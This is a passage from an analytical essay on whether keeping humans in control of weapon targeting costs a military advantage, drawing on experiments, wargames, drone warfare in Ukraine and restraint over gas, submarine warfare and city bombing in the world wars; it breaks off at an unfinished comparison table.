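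People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in machines. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 out of 5 in the practice rounds, which had no time limit. That is barely better than guessing, so taking advice may have been sensible.

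*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the original study. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and background in AI.

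Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust of AI a much bigger problem than deference. That figure is probably too high. It should cover only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but it is based on about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice. So it seems to include people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

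On this evidence, a human in the loop provides a real check, at least when trained people do a simple task. Real operators may do worse. The cadets had only a few bonus points in a course at stake, and the AI was wrong about half the time, which should keep anyone alert. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors when the machine is consistently very accurate. An accurate targeting system could therefore make its operators worse at catching its rare mistakes.

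### What ten seconds cost

The time limits in this experiment can represent a quick look at a screen, although they don't measure how long soldiers take. The table compares a 10-second decision with the time available in several engagements. The dogfight figure comes from HotHardware's *DARPA's AlphaDogfight Aerial Competition Results In Flawless AI Victory*, which puts the five bouts at about ten minutes of combat in total. The drone distances come from Brave1. The speeds, and the distance at which a ship first detects a missile, are round numbers chosen for illustration.

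| Engagement | Time available | Share taken by one 10-second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 300 m/s, first seen 24 km from a ship | 80 seconds | 13% |
| Missile at 900 m/s, first seen 24 km from a ship | 27 seconds | 38% |
| Average AlphaDogfight bout | 120 seconds | 8% |
| Drone at 20 m/s, last 500 m | 25 seconds | 40% |
| Drone at 20 m/s, whole 2 km flight | 100 seconds | 10% |

A person has time to approve a shot at a single slow missile. If eight arrive together, one operator who approves each shot separately needs the full 80 seconds and finishes as the missiles hit the ship. Against the faster missiles, two decisions leave only 7 seconds for the interceptors to stop them. Speed decides the outcome here unless the operator can approve the whole salvo as one group or the rule exempts missile defence.

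Even in missile defence, faster isn't always better. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths, in units that used the automatic settings by default. People also make mistakes. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

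In the dogfight, the handicap from human control depends on what the person has to approve. Requiring a human to choose each target is a small handicap, because the person chooses the enemy aircraft only once, at the start. That takes 10 seconds out of two minutes and may even be possible before the fight begins. Requiring a human to approve every shot would be unworkable and could lose the fight, because an aircraft at 200 metres a second travels 2 km while the person decides, and by then the chance to fire has gone.

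A drone attacking one vehicle gives the operator even more freedom, because the operator can choose the vehicle during the first 1.5 km and leave only terminal guidance for the last 25 seconds. But if jamming cuts the video link before the operator can see any vehicle clearly, an extra minute wouldn't help, because the operator has no target to approve. Machine targeting has an advantage here because it works without a radio link, not because it is faster.

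An operator runs short of time again when there are many drones to supervise. If ten drones each find a vehicle within the same 25 seconds, one operator can approve only two attacks. If the ten finds are spread over 100 seconds, the operator can approve them all. An army can also stagger the launches or use five operators, so part of the advantage of delegating is that it needs fewer trained people, which could matter a great deal to an army short of soldiers. A useful trial would give one person more and more drones to supervise, with and without jamming, and record both the vehicles hit and the vehicles wrongly attacked.

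All of this assumes that a decision takes 10 seconds. If the operator has to call a commander or check for civilians, the decision could take several minutes. That would rule out human approval for intercepting incoming missiles, but an attack on a parked truck could usually wait.

Speed therefore decides the outcome when targets appear faster than people can approve them and nobody could have approved them earlier.

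### Wargames with autonomous forces

In a wargame, people play out a conflict under rules that the designers set, so it can include weapons that don't exist yet. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) describes a commercial tabletop game adapted to fights between US and Russian companies, units of perhaps a hundred or more soldiers. Compared with fully autonomous vehicles and vehicles with crews, the remotely operated vehicles had weaknesses that opponents could easily exploit.

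The weakness came from remote control rather than human judgment, because people also made the decisions in the crewed vehicles. The result therefore supports the objection less than it first appears to. The designers had also written vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so the result partly reflects their assumptions. Driving a vehicle remotely needs a constant link, while approving a target needs only a brief one, so the game probably overstates how much the norm would disadvantage an army that lets software drive and asks a person only about targets.

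Remote control also sharply limits what operators can perceive, even when the link works, according to Breaking Defense's account of a tabletop game about a crisis in the South China Sea. Approving targets remotely may have the same drawback, because a person looking through a blurry camera may have less information than a crew at the scene.

RAND, the American research organisation, used another wargame to examine what happens when both sides make decisions at machine speed. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). In this imagined future, the United States, Japan and South Korea acted as a counterweight to a regionally dominant China, and every side had autonomous systems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reported that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation, and that players changed how autonomous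 their weapons were to signal resolve.

A game in which every side has autonomous systems can't show whether the escalation would have happened if only one side had them. In the terms of the game-theoretic models, it provides more evidence about the payoff when both sides delegate than about the temptation to delegate alone. The signalling is bad for the norm because players who increase autonomy to look determined are treating human control as something to give up in a crisis, when it matters most.

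*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the opposite conclusion about escalation. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. It randomly assigned them to two groups, only one of which knew how far a nuclear-armed rival had adopted AI. In the first round each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups. Over 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves.

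The CSIS experiment improved on RAND's by including a comparison group, but with 29 players it could have detected only a very large effect. CSIS also fixed the rival's moves in advance, so two fast systems could not escalate in response to each other. It varied what players knew about the rival's AI but did not vary whether weapons could attack without approval. The result is a reason to doubt that AI makes experienced officials reckless in the early stages of a crisis, but it doesn't contradict RAND's finding about autonomous systems already facing each other.

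### Why a win in a trial may not carry over to war

Banger had about ten minutes to find a weakness in Heron's program, while a real enemy could study captured drones for months and then change its camouflage, jamming or decoys. The players in Tarraf and colleagues' game often used robotic vehicles explicitly as bait, and a military could do the same to draw out an opponent's autonomous weapons.

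Governments may also decline to use a weapon that works. In an assessment of autonomous weapons for the defence of Taiwan, the Belfer Center expects US policymakers to limit the weapons' use against a Chinese blockade because of the risk of escalation. It also warns that optimists often underestimate how hard such weapons are to field.

The trials also leave out civilians. Suppose software recognises 95% of military trucks and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. It would perform very well on a range with only military trucks. But on a road with 100 military trucks and 5,000 civilian ones, it would attack 95 military trucks and 100 civilian ones, so more than half of its drones would hit the wrong vehicle.

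If a person then checks the targets, catching 90% of the false ones but also wrongly rejecting 20% of the real ones, the force attacks 76 military trucks and 10 civilian ones. It destroys fewer military trucks, but 88% of its drones hit a military target instead of 49%. These numbers are invented, and better software would narrow the gap. The example shows why human control can be a military advantage when drones are scarce, and a handicap when drones are plentiful and an army cares only about how many enemy trucks it destroys.

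## Combat evidence from Ukraine and other wars

Wars, unlike trials, involve civilians and enemies who adapt, and the war in Ukraine is the obvious place to look for evidence that waiting for a human decision loses battles. Both armies jam each other's radio links, and both can get small computers that let a drone find a target by itself. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely replace targeting by humans.

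Nobody seems to have published a case of weapons under human supervision losing to fully autonomous ones. The best battlefield figures show how much software helps a drone reach a target that a person has already picked. There are hardly any figures for drones that pick their own targets.

### How many drones it takes to hit a target

The most useful numbers come from Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that terminal guidance raises a drone's chance of success from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

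If each drone hits with probability p, an army needs 1/p drones per hit on average. That is 6.7 drones at a 15% hit rate and 1.3 at 75%, or about one-fifth as many. CSIS says the guided drones are three to four times more likely to succeed, which is rather low for its own figures. Its ranges of 10–20% and 70–80% imply a success rate between 3.5 times (20% to 70%) and 8 times (10% to 80%) as high.

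CSIS also reports that one or two drones can often do what used to take eight or nine. This fits fairly well with the average of 6.7, because a commander planning an attack probably wants a good chance of at least one hit. If drones fail independently and each has a probability p of hitting, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 15% each, eight drones give a 73% chance and nine give 77%. With terminal guidance, one drone gives 75% and two give 94%.

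Pilots' skill also matters a great deal:

| Pilot and drone | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical pilot, no terminal guidance | 15% | 6.7 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no terminal guidance | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Drone with terminal guidance | 75% | 1.3 |

For a highly skilled pilot, terminal guidance raises the success rate only 1.5 to 2.5 times, so much of the fivefold gain comes from letting an ordinary soldier do better than an expert. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which is valuable to an army short of trained pilots.

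These estimates come from people who use or sell the equipment, not from flight records. Even a success may not destroy the target, because the drones hit within what operators call a "reasonable radius". A drone will probably hit a tank but may miss the part where a hit would destroy it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying only about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, compared with nearly two million drones of all kinds. The first units to get such scarce equipment may have had better crews or easier targets, and Russian troops had little time to adapt. Still, the gain would be large even if the interviewees exaggerated. At a true success rate of 45%, an army would need 2.2 drones per hit, a third of the original number.

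### A person had already chosen the target

With the VGI-9, one of the most widely used guidance systems, the pilot flies the drone to the area, searches for a target on the video feed, confirms one by eye and switches on the lock. The software then steers. This helps because Russian troops often protect valuable equipment with jammers that work only within 200 or 300 metres. A pilot who locks on from a kilometre away loses the radio link only after choosing the target.

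The software also avoids the delay on the link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A truck at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 metres in that time, so a pilot steering by hand is aiming at a position the truck has already left.

Both weapons in the comparison, the one that hits 15% of the time and the one that hits 75%, therefore have a human in the loop. The drones with terminal guidance do better because they survive jamming and steer well, not because a machine selects the target. The figures also suggest a limit on how much machine selection could add. Terminal guidance has already multiplied hits by five, and if it achieves 75% when a person picks the target, even a perfect autonomous drone would give the army at most a third more hits from the same number of drones.

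This limit applies only where a pilot can see a target and lock onto it. If the link fails before then, a drone that needs approval can't attack, so every correct hit by an autonomous drone is a gain. The 75% may also exclude drones that never locked onto a target, in which case the room for improvement is larger. Counting drones also leaves out the reduction in operators, and CSIS describes replacing people on the battlefield as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's outnumbered forces.

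An army can remove soldiers from the battlefield and still keep its weapons under human control. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. People operated all of the machines remotely.

Fibre-optic control is another way to beat jamming while keeping the operator in control. The drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries video and commands as light, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. The operator can watch the target until impact and call off the attack at the last moment, which terminal guidance usually doesn't allow once the link is lost. However, Bondar (2026) points out in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that the cable adds weight, leaves less room for explosives and limits how long the drone can fly. It can also snag or break.

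A state that keeps the norm can still overcome jamming by having an operator lock the weapon onto a target from outside the jammer's range, or by controlling the weapon through a cable. A rival that ignores the norm therefore gains only the advantages autonomy offers beyond these two methods.

Distance alone doesn't require machine selection either. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which CSIS says is reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself. One operator described a target more than 1,250 km away and a 15-to-20-page plan with minute-by-minute instructions. The final approach is mainly manual, though Ukrainian officials won't explain how the operator keeps contact with the drone. Even if contact failed, people could have chosen the refinery weeks in advance because it doesn't move. Machine selection is most useful when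 the target is mobile and the weapon is out of contact with its operator.

Russia's mass-produced drones mostly follow the same pattern. The Molniya is a cheap strike aircraft made of foam and plywood, and its simplest version reportedly cost about $300 at first. Its operator marks a target, and simple image-matching software then follows the moving shape even if the link fails, without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus. Bondar reports that all the mass-produced versions now carry this kind of basic AI, and that Russian forces launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. They launched only about 400 Lancets, which are more sophisticated and cost around $50,000 each. Both armies' wide use of cheap terminal guidance suggests that it solves much of the jamming problem at a price they can afford, although software that reliably chooses targets may also not have been ready.

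### The V2U, a drone with no radio

In March 2025 CSIS concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine, mainly because the technology wasn't good enough. In April 2026 Bondar of CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat" and was still developing and using it despite civilian casualties. The system, the V2U, is a small winged drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg and an estimated range of 40–60 km, or more than 100 km in a petrol version.

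The inference rests largely on what Ukrainian specialists found in captured drones. V2Us from June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks, which could have linked them to an operator. Those from October and November had no modem or other means of communication, so nobody could have steered them or approved their targets in flight. They also carried an Nvidia computer powerful enough to analyse video on board. The software reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available object-detection program, to find vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

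A missing modem doesn't by itself show that a weapon chooses its own targets. A cruise missile can also fly without an operator, but a person chooses its target before launch. The V2U's camera and fast computer could be there only for navigation, since the drone compares the ground below with stored terrain when satellite signals fail. The case for full autonomy therefore depends on the detection software and on how the drones behave.

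In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as evidence that the drones chose the target themselves. However, the incident predates the earliest captured drones in her account, which still had modems. An operator could have redirected the group, or the link could have been down and the software in control. The incident is therefore weaker evidence of machine selection than the later drones that had no means of communication.

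Bondar also suggests that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven and recognise one another by painted markings on their wings, though she says she infers this from images. If she is right, the group has no radio traffic to jam, and when air defences hit one drone, the other drones can scatter and regroup.

Bondar's judgment that Russia has probably crossed the line seems reasonable, because otherwise a drone with detection software and no link to an operator would have to use that software for everything except finding targets. But her case study gives neither a hit rate nor a number of launches for the V2U, so it doesn't show whether a hundred V2Us destroy more targets than a hundred Molniyas, or how many of their victims are civilians. She writes that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion. A drone that does this will tend to attack whatever moves on a road, including people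 trying to leave the area near the front.

Russia's use of the V2U drone is good evidence that at least one rival will delegate targeting decisions to weapons, and that civilian deaths haven't been enough to stop it. But it doesn't show that delegating gives a military advantage. Russia could be using the drone because it works well, because nothing else works under certain kinds of jamming, or because Russia has little to lose by testing a mediocre weapon in combat.

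### Ukrainian strikes without an operator

Ukraine has apparently tested drones that find and attack targets on their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of soldiers killed by such drones became public on 10 June 2026. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he told New Scientist, as Tom's Hardware reports. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked what it found.

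The drones sent back no video. According to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, human-piloted drones later inspected the area, and Kokhanovskyy said they found a couple of soldiers and one truck. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* reports that he supplied the technology but didn't oversee the test. Small Wars Journal treats the report as unconfirmed.

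If the account is right and each of the three targets took one drone, the hit rate was 30%, about what CSIS reports for the weaker of the highly skilled pilots without terminal guidance. But with only ten drones, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. Several drones may have hit the same truck, some may have found nothing to attack, and another weapon could have killed the soldiers. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, notes that it is unclear how well the drones performed compared with human pilots.

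Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine never adopted the system more widely. The reports attribute this to Ukrainian rules against using AI for the final decision to attack, although the risk of hitting friendly troops or civilians would also have been a reason for caution. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, who serves in a drone unit, told reporters that his soldiers use software to lock onto and follow targets but don't use drones that select and attack targets on their own. The rules were still in force in mid-2026, more than six months after the captures of V2Us without modems. So even in a war for survival, Ukraine hadn't officially followed Russia in letting software make the final decision to attack. The rules may not have put Ukraine at much of a disadvantage if its software wasn't yet reliable enough to trust.

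Kokhanovskyy said the government was discussing with industry whether to relax the rule, and he'd like it to. He has a commercial interest in the decision, because his current company is developing an air-defence system called ALITA. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, ALITA will have 64 interceptor drones that launch automatically when a threat appears, but an operator will give the final command to attack. Two people will run the whole system, which should cut the staff needed by 70–80%.

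ALITA shows that an army can save most of the labour while keeping a human in the loop, at least on paper. A very large raid would be harder to handle. If the two operators split 64 approvals and take 10 seconds over each, they need 320 seconds, in which time a drone flying at an assumed 50 metres a second would cover 16 km. They would have enough time if radar detected the raid early, but not if the drones appeared a few kilometres away. Approving targets in groups would again mostly solve the problem.

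Ukrainian reports from later in 2026 describe practices closer to attack without human control. Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator") quotes someone praising AI that sees a target from a kilometre away, even when "you" may not see it, and steers the drone there. The remark doesn't make clear whether a pilot approves the target or the software attacks with nobody in the loop. A pilot who approves a target that only the software can see is formally in the loop but has no good way to check the choice.

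In September 2026 an expert interviewed in UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* said that an operator can bring a drone to the area of a target and, if the link fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself. That keeps a human in the loop if the operator has chosen a particular air-defence battery, but not if the drone attacks the first match in a library of military vehicles. The expert didn't expect the operator to disappear in the short or medium term, and he warned that a drone sent 200 km alone could go wrong on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

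Official figures don't separate these arrangements. Brave1, whose trial of guidance modules required only two hits out of three, says hits using AI terminal guidance have risen tenfold since the start of 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported. Brave1 gave no starting number or count of attempts, so the rise may simply mean that the army is using many more of these drones. For example, if AI-guided drones went from 100 hits in 200 attempts to 1,000 hits in 4,000, hits would rise tenfold while the success rate fell from 50% to 25%. By August the state's online marketplace for soldiers offered 46 AI products for drones, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026), and the defence ministry wanted machine vision and AI on every drone at the front.

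The tenfold rise is therefore evidence that soldiers are getting and using terminal guidance. It doesn't show whether the guidance has improved or whether machines are selecting targets. But it means that machine selection could spread quickly if Ukraine relaxes its rule.

### Libya and Iraq

Before these reports, the best-known claim of autonomous weapons attacking people came from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Tripoli government forces had used armed drones in 2020 against retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2, a small quadcopter that explodes on its target, and described it as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while choosing its own target. The manufacturer disputed the claim, saying that an operator has to select the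 target.

The dispute is hard to settle because a Kargu-2 looks the same in both modes. Even if the panel was right, the case provides little evidence about military advantage, because Haftar's troops were already retreating under attack from several kinds of weapon, and nobody knows how well the same drones would have performed under operators' control.

The American Patriot missile system provides better evidence about the risks of relying on automation. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, and then a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn say failures of automated tracking and identification contributed to these three deaths. Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so almost all the aircraft over the battlefield were friendly, and even a small error rate was dangerous.

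The accidents didn't depend on what weapons Iraq had, so they are a real example of a harm that could deter a state from delegating unilaterally. Here the harm was too small to deter the United States, which kept the Patriot because shooting down ballistic missiles was very valuable and people are often too slow to do it unaided.

The Patriot crews were also there to supervise, but they didn't prevent the deaths of the three airmen. An operator who sees an incoming missile on a screen and has only a few seconds to act has little reason to doubt the display. This is a problem for the norm as well as for autonomy, because a rule that only requires someone to watch may provide little protection. Requiring a person to approve each target would help only if that person had time and an independent way to check the target.

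### The comparison nobody has published

No public data from Ukraine or any other war compare how drones perform the same task when a person must choose the target and when software chooses it. A fair comparison would require terminal guidance in both groups, because otherwise the result would mix the effect of automated steering with that of automated target selection.

Hit rates alone wouldn't show whether autonomous or remotely piloted drones work better, because commanders may use them on different missions. Commanders have most reason to send autonomous drones where radio links fail, and those are the hardest missions. The autonomous drones could then have a lower hit rate and still be the better choice there. Their hit rate could instead overstate their performance if commanders used them only in areas full of enemy vehicles, where almost anything they hit would be a good target.

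It takes about 250 drones of each kind to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. That isn't many by the standards of this war, in which Russia launched nearly nine times that many Molniya-2s in a month. Either army could run the comparison by assigning the two modes at random on suitable missions, though that would mean using autonomous weapons in combat, which Ukraine's rule forbids.

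Until then, combat in which an operator can see the target offers little support for the claim of a large advantage, because terminal guidance already provides most of the gain there. The claim remains plausible for mobile targets beyond the range of any communications link. The V2U seems to have been built for missions against such targets, and outsiders are least likely to learn what it hit on those missions.

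## Gas, submarines and city bombing in the world wars

Between the world wars, governments singled out submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas as inhumane. All three had been used in the First World War, and military planners expected them to be useful again. Britain and Germany nevertheless began the Second World War promising to avoid them. In *Cooperation under Fire*, the political scientist Jeffrey Legro recounts that the submarine rules broke down shortly after the fighting started and restraint in bombing lasted about a year, but neither country used gas against the other.

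The same two governments were fighting the same war, so different stakes can't easily explain why one rule survived and two didn't. These cases are therefore unusually good evidence of how military competition affects a rule.

### Submarines

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 prohibited a submarine from sinking a merchant ship before putting the crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Lifeboats far from land didn't count as safe. The major powers, including Germany, reaffirmed the rule in a protocol of 1936. The rule let them keep their submarines and attack enemy trade, but not by surprise. A submarine survives mainly by hiding, but to obey the rule it had to surface near a ship that might carry a gun or radio for help.

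Hitler at first wanted his captains to obey the rule, because he hoped to avoid war with Britain and the United States. But on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the British liner Athenia, and 112 people died. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, reports that U-30's captain, Fritz-Julius Lemp, claimed the liner was zigzagging and had no lights on, but both claims were false. The evening was clear, and Lemp came close enough to see that the ship had no guns. He had explicit orders to follow the rule, but his training had taught him above all to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity.

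Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke at least the spirit of the protocol. German submarine officers then cited those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks. By October Germany was largely ignoring the rule in its attacks on British shipping, while Britain kept to it until the spring of 1940.

Proving a violation was hard even when a ship had clearly been sunk. In September 1939 a German naval staff memo suggested letting submarines sink darkened ships without warning, provided the captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. German officers later testified that the navy never issued such an order, but Lemp had already used much the same excuse. An army could just as easily falsify its records of who approved a drone's target.

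The United States gave up the rule faster than Germany had. On 7 December 1941, within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The order wasn't retaliation for a Japanese submarine campaign against merchant ships, and the United States had gone to war in 1917 partly over German attacks of this kind. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost.

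After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines. His lawyer put written questions to Admiral Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific. According to Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz*, the lawyer wanted to show that the US Navy had interpreted the rule exactly as the Germans did, and that the German campaign was therefore legal. In the judgment, which the history website PHDN reproduces, the tribunal held that a captain who cannot rescue a ship's crew must let the ship go, and that Dönitz's orders violated the protocol. But it cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and said that Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed" on his breaches of submarine law. He got ten years, as CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”* notes, for other crimes.

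The rule therefore survived as law, but the winners could hardly punish an enemy for something they had done themselves. A state considering letting machines make targeting decisions might reasonably expect the same leniency if its enemies do it too.

### City bombing

No treaty protected cities from bombing. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring states to promise not to bomb civilians or undefended cities, as long as their enemies did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed, but the promises were abandoned in stages.

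| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Germany bombs Warsaw, which it considers a defended city |
| 11–12 May 1940 | British bombers hit Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly by accident |
| 14 May | Germany bombs Rotterdam |
| 15 May | The British government approves a bombing offensive against Germany |
| 24 August | Twelve German bombers miss targets about 20 miles east of London and bomb the city |
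| 25 August | Britain sends about 100 bombers to Berlin |
| 7 September | Germany begins its sustained bombing of London |

Neither side reacted consistently to the other's violations. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, but it ignored the British raids of May 1940. Hitler allegedly blamed them on someone losing his head. In August, Churchill retaliated the day after a German raid killed four people, although he had good reason to think the raid was a mistake. Hitler was so angry about the German raid that he transferred the crews responsible to the infantry.

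Legro attributes the difference to what each air force thought bombers were for. The German air force had trained mainly to support the army. The Royal Air Force had spent twenty years preparing to win wars by bombing the enemy's homeland, and its long-time chief, Hugh Trenchard, had claimed that the effect on morale outweighed the physical damage by 20 to 1. Churchill had doubted this claim before the war. By July 1940 he saw bombing as the only way to beat Hitler, and on 20 July he asked about raids on Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date. The accident over London therefore looks more like an opportunity for Churchill than a cause of the raids on Berlin.

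Some historians instead think Churchill wanted to draw German bombers away from Britain's fighter airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence for this and points out that the fighter force was in much less trouble on 24 August than it would be two weeks later.

The rule was also vague. Factories and railway yards stood inside cities, so a bomber could aim at a permitted target and still kill the people living around it. A British analysis of aerial photographs in August 1941 found that only about one in three crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. At night, Bomber Command could not reliably hit anything much smaller than a city. Obeying the rule would have meant giving up most of its attacks, and in 1942 it officially adopted the morale of German civilians as a target. An army that can't communicate with its drones because of jamming would face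 a similar choice between keeping human control and carrying out the attack.

### Gas between Britain and Germany

A ban on gas failed in the First World War. The Hague Declaration of 1899 prohibited shells that spread asphyxiating gas, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, and its enemies soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited chemical warfare again, though many states reserved the right to reply in kind.

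In 1939 Britain and Germany promised each other not to use gas first, but both prepared for it anyway. In 1944 Churchill proposed moving workers out of gas production. Britain's Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised him to wait until after the Normandy landings, and he agreed. Germany made thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies didn't have, but German experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had it too. If fear of retaliation restrained him, that fear was based partly on the experts' mistake.

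The restraint applied only to combat. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers and gas vans. The Allies never retaliated with gas, although Roosevelt had threatened to do so if the Axis gassed soldiers or civilians of any Allied nation. According to Moon, in *Pressing at the Limits*, the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation asked the American chiefs of staff in September 1944 to apply that threat to the gassing of Jews.

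Britain came close to using gas first on two occasions. In June 1940, when a German invasion seemed likely, the head of the army, John Dill, proposed gassing German troops as they landed. His own officers objected. One, quoted in the Scottish newspaper The Herald, warned that Britain would be giving up the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in exchange for "a minor tactical surprise", and feared German retaliation against a crowded island. Another, Major General Henderson, said that people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won". Churchill took Dill's side, but the invasion never came. This episode is the best evidence here for Hoskins's claim about states under existential threat, since the leaders of a democracy that valued the rule were ready to break it to survive.

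The second occasion was in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and Churchill asked for a study of gas warfare against Germany. *Churchill's 'N'* (2006) quotes his memo, in which he wanted the study done "in cold blood by sensible people" and not by "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". He thought moral objections were absurd because everyone had used gas in the last war, when bombing open cities was forbidden, and now everyone bombed cities and gas was forbidden. He compared the change to changing fashions in the length of women's skirts.

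Military planners saw some use for gas if the Allied advance stalled in France or Italy. But the chiefs of staff, led by the air force, didn't want to replace the explosives and firebombs they trusted. They accepted that Britain could drop far more gas than Germany, but thought a gas attack would be harder for a democratic government to manage than for a dictatorship. Churchill was unconvinced but complained that he couldn't fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time.

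Both sides also deliberately overlooked or tried to hide gas incidents. When Polish defenders killed German soldiers with mustard gas at a bridge in 1939, the German army assumed that the Polish high command hadn't ordered it, and a German general stopped the foreign ministry from using the story as propaganda. In 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve men had mustard gas wounds, but headquarters decided there was too little objective evidence. In December 1943 German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas killed soldiers and civilians, and the Allies tried to hide what had happened.

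This tolerance probably helped the rule survive. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. His chiefs of staff were alarmed, partly because Britain had no way to check a Soviet accusation. In the game-theoretic models, a few false alarms can end an arrangement based on strict retaliation. Armies that preferred not to fight with gas avoided this by demanding very strong proof, although this demand would also have let an enemy get away with small violations.

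### Gas against enemies who could not reply in kind

Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it repeatedly in China. Ethiopia and China had few masks and little or no gas to retaliate with. In 1942, the British War Office ignored reports of Japanese gas attacks because it feared that retaliation would bring gas attacks on India. The chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

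The gas attacks in Ethiopia and China are what one would expect if only the fear of retaliation keeps states from using gas. But Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that the stigma against gas was applied selectively. European governments had treated the ban as part of "civilised" warfare and felt less bound by it in colonial wars. Italy justified its use of gas by claiming that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The victims in both cases were defenceless against gas, and their attackers saw them as uncivilised, so these cases don't show which mattered more.

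The Pacific war helps to separate them. American troops felt intense racial hatred for the Japanese and burned them out of caves with flamethrowers, but they didn't use gas, which would have worked very well in caves and tunnels. Nearly 7,000 Americans died on Iwo Jima alone, so the United States may have accepted serious losses to keep a rule that didn't legally bind it, since it hadn't ratified the Geneva Protocol.

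Price and Tannenwald go too far in saying there was no threat of retaliation in this case. Japan couldn't gas American cities, but it could have gassed more Chinese troops and civilians, and until May 1945 Germany might have taken American use of gas as permission to use it too. But the risk to Americans was small compared with the benefit, and stigma seems to explain some of the restraint.

### Four explanations

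The table shows how well four explanations fit the cases.

| Case | Fear of retaliation | Military value | Organisational culture | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
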